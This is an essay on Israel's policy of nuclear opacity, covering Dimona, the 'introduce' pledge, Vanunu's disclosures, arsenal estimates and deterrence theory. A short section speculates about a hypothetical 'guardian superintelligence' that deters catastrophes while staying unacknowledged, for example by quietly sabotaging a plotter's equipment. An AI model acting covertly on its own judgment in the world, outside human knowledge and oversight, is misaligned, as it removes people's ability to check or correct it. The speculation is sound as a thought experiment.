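# Nuclear opacity: deterrence by a capability that is suspected but never acknowledged

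## Israel's undeclared arsenal and the question it raises

Nuclear opacity (*amimut* in Hebrew) is a policy of neither confirming nor denying a nuclear capability that others widely believe exists. Israel is the main example. It was the sixth state to acquire nuclear weapons, and it is the only one of the nine that possess them never to have acknowledged it. Avner Cohen, an Israeli-American historian, has done much of the research that outsiders rely on. His *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, a 2019 statement for the British House of Lords, describes a government that refuses to say anything factual about its nuclear activities and encourages its citizens, by law and by custom, to do the same.

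Israel began its weapons programme in earnest in the second half of the 1950s. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Avner Cohen's Interview* (2018), Cohen dates the agreement with France, which supplied technical help, to 1957, and the start of the nuclear complex at Dimona, in the Negev desert, to 1958 or 1959. Technicians hurriedly assembled the first explosive devices in the weeks before the Six-Day War of June 1967. Cohen (2019), in *Israel's NC3 Profile*, says there were two, possibly three, and that it is still unclear how operational they were. Israel has never acknowledged a test, although Cohen thinks a flash detected by an American satellite over the South Atlantic in 1979 was probably one. No Israeli government has declared the arsenal either, a restraint that Israel and the United States agreed on privately in 1969. The Algemeiner's *How Israel's Shift from 'Deliberate Ambiguity'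 to 'Selective Disclosure' Could Prevent a Catastrophic War* (2026), an opinion article, still treats the silence as current policy and urges Israel to relax it. The details of this history are less certain than its outline, and Cohen, in *Israel*, a book chapter of 2008, warns that even the core facts are tentative and at times speculative. He had few Israeli documents on the weapons work itself and relied on American archives and more than 150 interviews.

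### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means persuading people not to do something by changing what they expect to happen if they do it. Deterrence by punishment makes them expect harm in return, while deterrence by denial makes them expect the act to fail. Railways use both. A passenger without a ticket can still make the journey but risks a penalty fare far higher than the ticket price, which is deterrence by punishment. A ticket gate is deterrence by denial because it stays shut to anyone without a ticket.

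The penalty fare also shows what a threat of punishment needs to work. The railway must have the capability to punish, which means inspectors who can catch people and charge them. Passengers must believe that the inspectors have the will to do so, which strategists usually discuss as credibility. Passengers must also know the rule. In strategy, the red line is the act that would trigger the threatened response, and it doesn't deter people who don't know where it is. Finally, passengers need assurance, the implied promise that those who comply will not be harmed. If inspectors also fined passengers with tickets, nobody would have a reason to buy one.

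Textbook accounts of deterrence differ in wording and in how many requirements they list, but they agree that a state must communicate a good deal to its adversary. PolicyEd's *Deterrence*, a teaching page, names capability, credibility and clear communication. Seaton, Gardner and Porter (1980), in *On Deterrence*, a collection of articles by military officers, discuss "publicity" and "clarity of intent" among the principles. Oliker, Staerk and colleagues, writing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, argue that the purpose of nuclear weapons requires at least some transparency, because a state that wants to frighten off an attacker has to convince the attacker that it is able and willing to do something terrible.

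Israel states none of this openly about nuclear weapons. It does not acknowledge a nuclear capability, publishes no red lines for nuclear use and, as Cohen points out, has never explicitly threatened any country with nuclear weapons. It has therefore declared no will to carry out such a threat, and it has given no assurance about whom its weapons would spare. The closest it comes to an official position is an old pledge not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its conventional forces, by contrast, are in plain sight. Yair Evron, an Israeli strategist writing for E-International Relations, credits them with most of the country's deterrence and treats the undeclared weapons as extra insurance.

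In the doctoral dissertation *Opacity in an era of transparency*, Peters-Van Essen observes that the mismatch between theory and practice extends beyond Israel, since the states that acquired nuclear weapons after the first five have largely avoided acknowledging either the weapons or the circumstances in which they would use them. *Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* (2015) credits Israel with effective deterrence of non-conventional attacks despite its departure from the rules. The departure is easy to show, but it is much harder to show that the weapons prevented attacks, because there may be other reasons why no attack came.

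*Opaque Nuclear Strategy* (Choi 2017), a master's thesis by a South Korean air force officer, starts by questioning whether undeclared weapons deter at all, since an enemy who does not recognise that they exist has nothing to fear. The doubt is fair, but an enemy can recognise that the weapons exist without hearing about them from their owner. A general who has concluded from intelligence reports that Israel has the bomb has much the same reason for caution as one who heard it from the prime minister. Acknowledgement, meaning an official statement by the holder, or by a government that speaks with authority, that the capability exists, is one of several ways an enemy can come to believe in it.

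Outsiders can assess a state's nuclear capability by photographing a reactor and estimating how much plutonium it makes, but they have no comparable way to learn what the state's red lines are or what it would do if someone crossed them.

Cohen writes that Israeli defence intellectuals were asking by the mid to late 1960s how the country could deter anyone with a bomb it could never admit to having. They also saw that Israel could hardly use such a weapon without an explicit warning, which is awkward to give when the arsenal is unacknowledged. By Cohen's account, Israeli doctrine answers this by requiring a "demonstration" use before any real one. Israel would then end its silence when it had to make a specific threat.

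### Three uncertainties under one word

Journalists and many scholars call the Israeli policy "nuclear ambiguity". The term conflates three questions: whether the weapons exist, how many and what kind Israel has, and when Israel would use them. An outsider can be nearly certain about one of these and know almost nothing about another.

There is little doubt left that Israel's arsenal exists. Evron calls the official posture a "diplomatic fiction" and says nobody internationally has doubted the capability for quite some time. Lawrence Freedman, in *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity*, recalls that in 1974, as a young researcher, he was already asking whether an "evident but unacknowledged capability" was making Arab governments more careful.

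The size and make-up of the arsenal are uncertain. Ramberg, in *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, a review of Cohen's second book on the subject, writes that no one believes the official line, yet no one can quite establish the extent of the programme. Cohen compiled estimates ranging from 60 bombs to more than 400, and about 90 is now a common figure. Experts also disagree about the types of weapons. The American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in 1991 that Israel had built tactical weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Cohen believes that Israel may have finished the research for such weapons and then decided not to produce them, but he calls his own account of the arsenal's design educated guesses.

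How much this second uncertainty matters depends on what an adversary intends. If a government is deciding whether to risk losing its capital, 90 warheads deter it about as well as 300. A government hoping to destroy the whole arsenal in a surprise attack would care a great deal about the number of weapons and even more about their location, so poor information would work in Israel's favour.

The conditions of use are the most obscure. Cohen reports four red lines that Israeli thinkers drew up in the 1960s:

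- a successful Arab military advance into populated areas within Israel's post-1949 borders;
- the destruction of the Israeli air force;
- massive air attacks on Israeli cities, or possible chemical or biological attacks on them;
- the use of nuclear weapons against Israeli territory.

This list is a historian's reconstruction of an internal debate. Israel has never announced one, and an adversary today cannot tell whether any of it still holds. The invasion scenario called for denial, with the bomb used to stop an army, but the planners could not find a good moment to use it. An explosion after the invaders had broken through would be too late to be of military use and would endanger nearby Israeli troops and civilians, while one before they reached the border would be too early to be politically acceptable. After looking at the wars of 1967, 1973 and 1991, Cohen concludes that it is almost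 inconceivable that Israel would use the weapons in response to anything short of a direct nuclear attack. Retaliation for a nuclear attack would be punishment rather than denial, and it is the threat that outsiders can most easily infer.

Cohen calls the policy "opacity", a concept he and Benjamin Frankel developed in an article they wrote in 1987 and 1988, according to the National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'*. The word suggests an obstructed view of something that is certainly there, which fits Cohen's view that friends and foes alike know Israel has the bomb. "Ambiguity" would suggest evidence that a reasonable person could read either way. Cohen's 2008 chapter also uses "nuclear ambiguity", in the passage on how to deter with a weapon one cannot admit to, but using only "opacity" is more helpful because it distinguishes a lack of admission from a lack of knowledge.

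Cohen and Frankel also tried to describe what an opaque arsenal looks like in practice. In Choi's summary of their published 1990 version, they take the American wartime bomb project as the model of open development and divide it into eight steps, from building the first reactor to deploying finished weapons. The fourth step is a full-scale test followed by a political declaration, and a state that chooses opacity pauses before that step or skips it. Such a state also denies having nuclear weapons, makes no direct nuclear threats, adopts no military doctrine for the weapons and does not deploy them. It allows no open debate about nuclear policy and keeps the programme separate from its other policies.

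Israel fits this description imperfectly. It declines to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons, which is different from denying it. In a statement to the House of Lords, Cohen describes a widespread belief that Israel can deliver nuclear weapons by missile, aircraft and submarine, which is hard to reconcile with having deployed none. The features that fit best are the absence of a test, a declaration and a threat, all things a government can refrain from doing in public.

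### The guardian question

The Israeli case suggests a question about a hypothetical guardian superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans that protects humanity from catastrophes such as nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. Could people's suspicion that it exists deter them from attempting such acts, even if it never revealed itself?

A secret guardian is one that nobody suspects. An opaque guardian is one that people suspect, but that neither the guardian nor any government with authority to speak about it has acknowledged. A declared guardian is one that everybody openly knows about. Israel's history provides a precedent for moving from secret to opaque. Diskaya's dissertation on the Israeli programme describes how a strategy of total nuclear secrecy evolved over the years into the present refusal to confirm or deny.

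The protection a guardian can offer depends on whether it is secret, opaque or declared. A secret guardian could stop a laboratory from producing a virus, but it could not deter anyone from trying, because people don't fear something they don't suspect exists. A declared guardian could in principle make a textbook threat by showing what it can do, saying which acts it forbids, and promising to leave everyone else alone. An opaque guardian would have to rely, as Israel does, on whatever people had worked out on their own.

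A guardian would probably have less established belief to rely on than Israel does. Almost everyone who deals with Israel assumes it has the bomb, which is a familiar type of weapon, and Israel is a state with a known territory and known enemies. People might only faintly suspect that a guardian exists, and they might disagree about what it could do and which acts it would treat as catastrophic. Since even its existence could be in doubt, "ambiguity" would describe its position better than it describes Israel's.

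On the other hand, a guardian might depend less on punishment than a nuclear state does. Someone planning to release a virus would have a reason to give up if he suspected that his cultures would quietly die and his equipment would break, even if he expected no retaliation. This is deterrence by denial. It depends on people believing that the guardian can and will interfere, but it leaves them much less to guess about whom the guardian might harm.

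## How suspicion is created without an admission

Outsiders gradually came to believe that Israel had the bomb, over about a quarter of a century. The first evidence was American intelligence reports about a building site in the desert. Later evidence included missiles with no obvious conventional purpose, a diplomatic argument over what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons, and photographs that a technician had taken inside the plant. Israel confirmed none of this and tried to keep most of it secret.

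### The reactor at Dimona

A nuclear reactor is hard to hide in open desert. In December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, an American intelligence body, reported that Israel's Dimona project included a plant for producing plutonium and concluded that the project was related to nuclear weapons, according to The Irish Times' *Israel-Iran conflict* (2025). The plant was stronger evidence of a weapons program than the reactor, because many countries run reactors for research. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel and stays there until somebody extracts it chemically, and a small country with no nuclear power stations has few reasons to build an extraction plant unless it wants bombs.

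Israel's own explanations added to the suspicion. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* recounts that Israeli officials told the Americans Dimona was a textile factory. A cover story like this works only until someone identifies the building, and then it becomes evidence that the owner has something to hide. NewsNation also writes that Israel kept the work hidden for a decade, which overstates the cover story's success, since American intelligence correctly suspected what Israel was building within about three years of the start of construction. For most of the 1960s, though, Israel did hide how far the work had progressed.

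Israel controlled what American visitors saw at Dimona. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations arranged yearly visits there, partly to calm the region. In 1964, soon after China's first nuclear explosion, Washington requested a visit in a message reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Washington wanted to be able to assure all parties that none of them had or was seeking the bomb, and it warned that Arab suspicion was likely to focus even more on Israel. Cohen and Burr (2006) write in *Israel crosses the threshold* that the Israelis were adept at concealing their activities from the visitors, and that Israel had reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966.

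The visits misled the people who relied on them, and suspicion spread unevenly even inside a friendly government with access to the site. In January 1968 a State Department paper cited these "irregular visits" as grounds for being "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had no weapons programme. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, a commentary on the declassified documents, notes that some people in the CIA had thought otherwise since 1966 but had not told the State Department. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, met senior Israelis in January 1965 and told American diplomats that he was nearly certain a weapons project had begun, according to the Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). Most officials in the Johnson administration disagreed with him.

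### Missiles that make little sense without warheads

In the early 1960s Israel ordered a ballistic missile from the French firm Dassault, and the Israeli version became known as the Jericho. Ballistic missiles of that period were expensive and inaccurate, and each could carry only a modest load of ordinary explosive. An aircraft could drop more bombs with better aim and fly again. Anyone who learned of the order had to ask what kind of warhead Israel planned to put on the missiles. Cohen describes the project as directly tied to Israel's nuclear commitment.

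Israeli officials seem to have understood how this looked. In September 1968 Yigal Allon, the deputy prime minister, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the missile project was dead and that Israel was not making the missile itself. Neither claim was accurate. In June 1969 a CIA general told a White House committee that Israel already had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

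Israel was also buying huge quantities of uranium, including a shipload of processed ore diverted from Belgium in 1968, and American intelligence had information about Israeli air force exercises that seemed to involve nuclear weapons. Even so, Cohen and Burr call the intelligence of 1969 partial and inconclusive. American officials couldn't tell whether Israel had finished weapons or was days or hours away from having them. Joseph Sisco, an assistant secretary of state, thought Israel might keep every component ready and leave only the final assembly and testing undone.

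People who study Israel's German-built Dolphin submarines reason in a similar way, though from weaker evidence, because submarines are also useful in conventional war. Beyond Nuclear International's *A new report from ICAN looks at the reality and implications* (2024), an article from an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites former German officials who said they had known the submarines would carry nuclear missiles. Analysts have also noticed that some of the torpedo tubes have an unusual diameter that might suit an Israeli cruise missile.

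Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test, the usual way for a new nuclear state to remove doubt. Outsiders still had grounds for thinking that its engineers could design a working bomb without exploding one, because France shared data from the nuclear tests it held in the Sahara between 1960 and 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Whether the 1979 flash was an Israeli test remains unresolved. According to Dilawar's *The only mystery about Israel's nukes is when they might be used*, American intelligence concluded that it was, but a panel that President Carter appointed rejected that conclusion.

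### What "introduce" means

Since the mid-1960s, Israeli governments have repeated that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". Israel did not yet have a weapon when they first said this, so the pledge was true under any meaning of "introduce". After Israel assembled its first devices in 1967, the pledge was true only if owning a bomb does not count as introducing one.

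In the autumn of 1968, Israel wanted to buy fifty F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers from the United States. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, had just opened for signature, and American officials hoped to use the aircraft to get Israel to sign. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who led the American side, also wanted Israel to make no nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent, and to accept inspections of certain sites twice a year.

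Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, rejected these terms on 8 November. According to the American minutes, published as Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said Israel had not come to "mortgage" its sovereignty, "not even for 50 Phantoms". He objected to the word "inspect" even for Dimona, because an inspector, unlike a visitor, is not a guest. Warnke offered to write "visit" instead. When Rabin replied that the two countries already had an agreement on visits, Warnke said it covered only Dimona and not the places where Israel was making missiles, and the American note-taker recorded nervous laughter from the Israelis.

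Israel complained to the White House, which told Warnke's superiors to end the argument over a joint memorandum. Warnke still tried to find out what Israel's pledge meant, and he and Rabin debated definitions on 12 November. Rabin argued that an untested device was not yet a usable weapon, so a country could introduce nuclear weapons only by testing them. Warnke answered that nobody had tested the Hiroshima bomb before its use. According to Cohen and Burr, Rabin also required the owner to have declared the weapons publicly. On that reading, Israel could own any number of untested, unannounced bombs without breaking its pledge.

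Warnke said years later that Rabin's definition convinced him Israel already had the bomb. The inference was sensible, since a government without bombs could have promised not to possess any and given up nothing it had at the time. It wasn't conclusive, because a government that only wanted to keep the option open would also have resisted the promise. But Warnke had another reason to be suspicious. Two months earlier, Allon had assured Rusk that Israel had no nuclear weapons and had appeared to treat not introducing them and not possessing them as the same thing, whereas Rabin now insisted they were different.

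The two sides never agreed on a definition, so they exchanged letters that did not require either to endorse the other's terms. Rabin repeated the pledge and promised that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In his letter, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces, Warnke accepted these assurances but stated that "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms would count as introducing them. Rabin telephoned to make sure this did not commit Israel to the American definition, and Warnke agreed to change a sentence. Israel received the aircraft without signing the treaty.

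The Nixon administration tried again in July 1969. At a meeting recorded in the State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), it asked for an assurance that "will not introduce" meant "will not possess", and Rabin gave none. In a memo to Nixon that month, quoted by Ynetnews, Kissinger wrote that the Israelis plainly thought the pledge allowed them to possess the weapons. Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached their private understanding that September.

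The formula has lasted because an Israeli leader can repeat it without lying, at least by Rabin's definition, whether the country has no warheads or hundreds. Outsiders therefore can't work out the size of the arsenal from it, though they can learn something from Israel's refusal to explain it.

### Vanunu's photographs

Earlier evidence had come from people who saw Dimona from outside or visited it under escort. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked there as a technician, gave the *Sunday Times* of London a detailed description of the complex and dozens of photographs he had taken secretly. The photographs showed an underground plant for separating plutonium and what appeared to be models of bomb components. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and examine the pictures before publishing the story that October.

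The experts could estimate the arsenal because Vanunu knew how much plutonium passed through the plant. His figures implied about 40 kilograms a year. If a bomb needs about 4 kilograms, that is enough for ten bombs a year, and ten to twenty years of production gives the newspaper's estimate of 100 to 200 weapons. This estimate relies on one man's memory of the production rate, applies that rate to years when he mostly didn't work at the plant, and assumes that Israel turned all the plutonium into bombs.

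Later figures suggest that the rate was too high, or that the plant did not sustain it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, estimates that Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by the beginning of 2025. Over roughly sixty years of operation, that averages about 15 kilograms a year, well under half of what Vanunu's account implied. His testimony was much better evidence that Israel was making plutonium for weapons than of how many weapons it had. Cohen writes that after the disclosure a worldwide consensus emerged that Israel had a small but advanced arsenal, although estimates still ranged from under 100 warheads to 300.

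Israeli agents had meanwhile lured Vanunu to Italy, kidnapped him and taken him to Israel by sea. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Israel wanted to deter other insiders, but the punishment also made his story more believable, because governments do not usually kidnap and imprison someone for making up a story.

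Vanunu's disclosures strengthened deterrence, but a security failure explains them more simply than a decision by Israel to let him talk. He revealed far more technical detail than a warning to Arab governments would have needed, and Israel took a considerable diplomatic risk by kidnapping him on the territory of a friendly state.

### Censorship, slips and signals

Israeli journalists may write about the arsenal as long as the information appears to come from abroad. They submit their articles to the military censor and attribute what they print to "foreign reports". Ynetnews' *Israel has 90 nuclear warheads*, for example, credits the figure to a research institute in Stockholm. Ynet's Hebrew article *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* ("A new circular structure in Dimona"), published in November 2026, summarizes American estimates of the arsenal at length. It notes that its details come from an American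 paper and that the censor approved them for publication.

The censor therefore does little to stop Israelis, or Iranians who read Hebrew, from learning what foreign experts believe, but it can hold back Israeli confirmation. An estimate from Stockholm is still only an estimate when an Israeli newspaper reprints it, while the same number from an Israeli general would come close to an acknowledgement. The censor's approval also doesn't show that an estimate is right. If the censor cut only accurate figures, readers could learn the truth from what was missing, so it makes sense to let both accurate and inaccurate ones through.

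Insiders have also dropped hints in print. Munya Mardor, the founding director of Israel's weapons development authority, published a memoir in 1981 that quotes his diary for 28 May 1967. He describes visiting an "assembly hall" where teams were preparing a weapon system of "enormous, perhaps fateful, value". He never says what it was, so the passage meant little to readers who did not already suspect the answer. No one suggested in print that Mardor meant the first nuclear devices until the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn did so in 1992, and Cohen published a confirmation from an anonymous source in 1998.

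Politicians have been less careful. In a December 2006 interview with German television, Ehud Olmert, then prime minister, named Israel alongside the United States, France and Russia while speaking of countries with nuclear weapons. His aides denied that he had meant to confirm anything. Twenty years later, *'Israel's' Secret 90-Warhead Nuclear Arsenal Revealed*, published by the Hezbollah outlet Al-Ahed News, still cites the remark as an apparent admission. In November 2023 Amichai Eliyahu, the heritage minister, told a radio interviewer that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one of the possibilities. The prime minister suspended him from cabinet meetings, and Eliyahu said he had spoken metaphorically, a defence that Tunisie Focus' *Le SIPRT estime qu'Israël disposerait de 90 ogives nucléaires* also mentions.

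Both remarks look like slips. Olmert was arguing about Iran and seems to have included Israel in a list of nuclear powers by mistake. A planned disclosure probably wouldn't have required a prime minister to look careless. Eliyahu's ministerial post gave him no role in nuclear policy. Neither remark added to what foreign experts already believed, and the quick retractions let Israel return to its usual position.

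There is better evidence that Israel has encouraged suspicion in less embarrassing ways. In February 1966 Rusk told the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, that Israel was apparently following a policy "designed to create ambiguity in the Arab world". According to the record kept by the Jewish Virtual Library, he complained that it was creating ambiguity in Washington as well. Rusk was inferring Israel's motives and had no Israeli document to prove them, but he thought the ambiguity came from a policy rather than a series of leaks.

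The clearest recent case is a photograph from 2026. During that year's war with Iran, a Dolphin-class submarine surfaced off the Israeli coast. The army reportedly described this as routine activity and cleared a picture of it for publication, according to Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, as quoted in The National. They also think that Israel has sent submarines through the Suez Canal in recent years, probably as a deterrent signal to Iran. The army cleared the photograph deliberately, though its purpose is open to argument. The picture contained no nuclear information, so it could frighten only people who already believed that such submarines carry nuclear missiles. For them, it was a reminder that at least one was at sea.

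### From plutonium to ninety warheads

Kristensen and Knight-Boyle published a new estimate of Israel's arsenal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026. They worked from satellite images, declassified and leaked documents, estimates of plutonium production and the weapons that might carry a warhead. Their article cites the fissile materials panel's figure of 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 160 to 250 weapons, but they put the arsenal at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021.

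If Israel has 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and each weapon uses 4 to 5 kilograms, it could have built 160 to 250 weapons. On the same assumptions, an arsenal of 90 warheads would contain 360 to 450 kilograms, leaving at least 350 kilograms, and possibly more than 600, outside the warheads. Israel National News' *Study* reports that Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think Israel is probably keeping some plutonium as a strategic reserve, and that operational needs and the number of delivery systems also limit the arsenal.

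Counting delivery systems lowers the estimate, because a warhead with nothing to carry it adds little to the threat. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate that Israel has up to 50 Jericho missiles and suppose that only one or two of its many F-16 squadrons have a nuclear role. According to Tunisie Focus, the Stockholm institute's 2025 breakdown gives about 30 bombs for aircraft and up to 50 warheads for missiles. The remaining ten or so, from a total of 90, are presumably for the submarines.

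The missile count is the weak point of the estimate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, considers 24 nuclear-capable Jerichos likely and calls figures of 50 to 100 sensationalist. Counting 24 missile warheads instead of 50 lowers the total to about 64. But if Israel keeps spare warheads in storage, the total could be well above 90. Nobody outside Israel has counted the warheads, so an estimate that stays the same for five years may reflect a lack of new information as much as a stable arsenal.

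Recent satellite images of Dimona give only limited evidence of what is being built there. *Construction Detected at Israeli Nuclear Weapons Site* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Associated Press showed images of new construction to seven experts in 2025. All seven linked the work to the weapons programme, but only three judged it to be a new heavy-water reactor. One expert, Jeffrey Lewis, thought it was probably a reactor but called this judgement "circumstantial". Images from 2026 showed a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle found no sign that it was related to a reactor and suggested that it might be a storage tank.

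### The features Cohen and Frankel listed

Three features on Cohen and Frankel's 1990 list required some organisation: the lack of open debate, the separation of the weapons programme from the rest of government, and the absence of deployment. Cohen's later research shows how Israel put them in place.

Israel limited debate about its nuclear project from the start, even among its leaders. David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, excluded almost all his ministers and generals from the project, as well as parliament's oversight committees. In 1962 he let a small group of politicians discuss its future privately. Some wanted a nuclear-armed military and others wanted to rely on conventional forces, and he decided that the army would stay conventional. The bomb became insurance controlled by the prime minister, and the generals had no nuclear doctrine to publish.

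Job titles helped keep the weapons work separate from the rest of government. In 1966 the government announced that it was reviving the Israel Atomic Energy Commission under Israel Dostrovsky, a scientist. It also secretly put him in charge of a new body, the Scientific Authority, which ran the weapons work. Officials could then truthfully tell visitors who was responsible for nuclear research without mentioning the bomb.

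According to Cohen, one of Israel's founding nuclear principles was to keep nuclear components apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle think the warheads for aircraft are kept disassembled in underground facilities away from the air bases. This fits Rabin's definition, since a disassembled weapon in storage is even further from being "introduced" than an untested bomb. A submarine on patrol cannot follow this practice because its crew could not retrieve warheads stored on land. If the Dolphins do carry nuclear missiles to sea, Israel has deployed nuclear weapons in any ordinary sense of the word, and Cohen asks whether the country still keeps to its old principles.

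## How an uncertain threat can deter

A threat can deter without being certain. Most passengers buy a ticket to avoid the penalty fare, even on lines where inspectors rarely appear. Similar reasoning applies to a suspected nuclear arsenal. A simple calculation shows roughly how likely punishment has to be before an attack stops being worth the risk.

### The threshold

Suppose an attacker gains G if it goes unpunished and loses L if the victim punishes it. Let p be the attacker's credence that the weapon exists, meaning the probability it gives to that, and let q be the chance that the owner would use the weapon against this particular act. The chance of punishment is p × q, so on average the attack brings

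(1 − p × q) × G − p × q × L.

If the attacker gets nothing by staying at home, the attack is a bad bet when this sum is below zero. Rearranging the terms, the threat deters when

p × q > G / (G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter even when their use is unlikely, because the loss would be so large.

Now suppose the attacker is 95% sure that the weapon exists but sees only a 0.2% chance that the owner would use it in response to a lesser act, such as the shelling of a border post. The chance of punishment is then 0.19%, about a fifth of the threshold. The attack has an average gain of about 8, so the attacker goes ahead. If the owner removed all doubt by announcing its weapons, the chance of punishment would rise only to 0.20%.

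| Belief that the weapon exists (p) | Chance of use (q) | Chance of punishment (p × q) | Result with a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.19% | Attack |
| 100% | 0.2% | 0.20% | Attack |
| 95% | 2% | 1.9% | No attack |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | No attack |

The risk to an attacker doubles if either p, the chance that the arsenal exists, or q, the chance that it would be used, doubles. Once outsiders are nearly sure that an arsenal exists, with p at 95%, for example, its owner can strengthen the threat much further only by making use seem more likely. Doubt about use then matters much more than doubt about existence. If few people believe that a country has the weapons, doubt about existence matters more.

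The value of q also depends on the act being deterred. If Israel's enemies agree with Cohen that it is very unlikely to use its nuclear weapons over anything less than a nuclear attack, q is close to zero for a border raid and far higher for a nuclear strike on Tel Aviv. The same arsenal could therefore deter a nuclear strike without deterring a raid.

Desperate attackers are harder to deter. If the attacker in the example expected to lose 90 by doing nothing because its position was steadily worsening, the threshold would rise from about 1% to about 10%.

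### Existential deterrence and the rocking boat

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in June 1983 about "existential deterrence," the idea that large nuclear arsenals deter by existing. On this view, governments are cautious because they cannot know where a nuclear war would lead, and this caution doesn't depend on anyone's declared doctrine or war plans.

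Existential deterrence works mainly through L. If the attacker would lose 1,000,000 instead of 1,000 when punished, the threshold falls to about 0.001%, and the 0.19% risk that failed to prevent the attack above is far more than enough. This is encouraging for a country like Israel, which has weapons but no published doctrine. However, Bundy was writing about the United States and the Soviet Union, which had thousands of acknowledged warheads and many ways to start a war unintentionally. A huge L does not deter an attacker who is certain that the owner would never use the weapon over the act in question, because q is then zero.

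*The Strategy of Conflict*, by the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980; first published in 1960), explains how q can be above zero even when the owner would rather not carry out the threat. Few people will believe a government that promises suicidal retaliation. But the government can make what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance" by creating a situation that might get out of hand. He imagined two people in a boat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. He is more convincing if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, because he no longer has to persuade anyone that he would choose to drown.

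The danger has to be real. Schelling argued that a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping the war under control, such as sending troops into a disputed area or bringing in new weapons. It can't simply announce, as he put it, that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper as one walks down it, with neither the walker nor the onlookers knowing quite how great the risk of slipping is.

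Both sides share this risk, so it is dangerous to keep up. In one of Schelling's examples, each week that the enemy fails to comply carries a 1% chance of enormous disaster. After a year, the chance that the disaster has happened is about 41%.

Schelling was sceptical of the advice to "keep the enemy guessing" about whether a state would retaliate. If the defender is still free to choose, the enemy may guess that it would rather not strike back when the time came, particularly if the attack proceeds in moderate steps. The defender's refusal to commit itself then seems to confirm the guess. Uncertainty is useful when the outcome depends partly on things nobody fully controls, including false alarms, panic, misunderstandings and officials acting on delegated authority.

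Much of the uncertainty about when Israel would use its weapons is the less useful kind. Outsiders don't know what the prime minister would decide, but they know the choice would be deliberate. Israel also seems to have left little room for accidents. If it does keep its aircraft warheads disassembled, a border skirmish is very unlikely to cause an accidental nuclear explosion. These precautions make everyone safer, but they also keep q low for minor attacks. It would be higher in a war that threatened the country's survival, because an enemy couldn't count on frightened ministers with poor information to stay calm.

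### Do attackers calculate like this?

Leaders do not multiply two probabilities before going to war. Even if they tried, they could not tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk, and the decision to attack in the example above depends on that difference.

*On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, in Military Strategy Magazine, makes a related objection to Schelling's ideas about bargaining and coercion. It draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who disliked models that concentrate on one cause and neglect others such as chance, fear and passion. The objection is fairer to the formula, which assumes an attacker who calculates calmly and knows every payoff, than to the rocking boat, a threat that works only because of chance and fear.

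Real attackers could err in either direction. An attacker who treats a small risk as no risk will go ahead even when the risk is above the formula's threshold. One who dreads nuclear weapons may hold back at a risk far below it, and existential deterrence depends on such dread being common.

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a RAND Corporation paper, Daniel Ellsberg tried to allow for such errors. The Soviet Union might attack even if American estimates indicated that it would do better to wait, because the estimates could be wrong, circumstances could change, or Soviet behaviour could be impulsive, badly coordinated or unauthorised. He thought all of these were less likely to cause a war if attacking looked much worse than waiting, not just slightly worse. A country that relies on deterrence should therefore aim well above the threshold.

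The formula is still useful for comparisons because it suggests which changes would make an attack less attractive and which would hardly matter. It can't predict whether a particular leader will attack.

### Why a country without weapons would also stay silent

So far p has been fixed, but an attacker's belief about a silent country depends partly on who else is silent. If silence protects a country that has nuclear weapons, a country without them can stay silent too and hope for the same protection. Economists call it pooling when countries of different types behave the same way, so that an observer learns nothing from their behaviour.

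Each additional bluffer makes silence a weaker deterrent. Suppose attackers think an armed country would retaliate with a probability of 5%, and the overall risk of retaliation needed to deter them is still about 1%. Then p, the probability that a silent country is armed, must be at least about 20%. If one of five silent countries is armed, silence is just enough to deter an attack on any of them. If another bluffer joins them, p falls to about 17%, and silence no longer protects any of the six.

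Pooling also requires the armed countries to stay silent, and it is not obvious why they would, since they could distinguish themselves from the bluffers by showing their weapons. If every armed country did this, attackers would conclude that any country still silent had no weapons.

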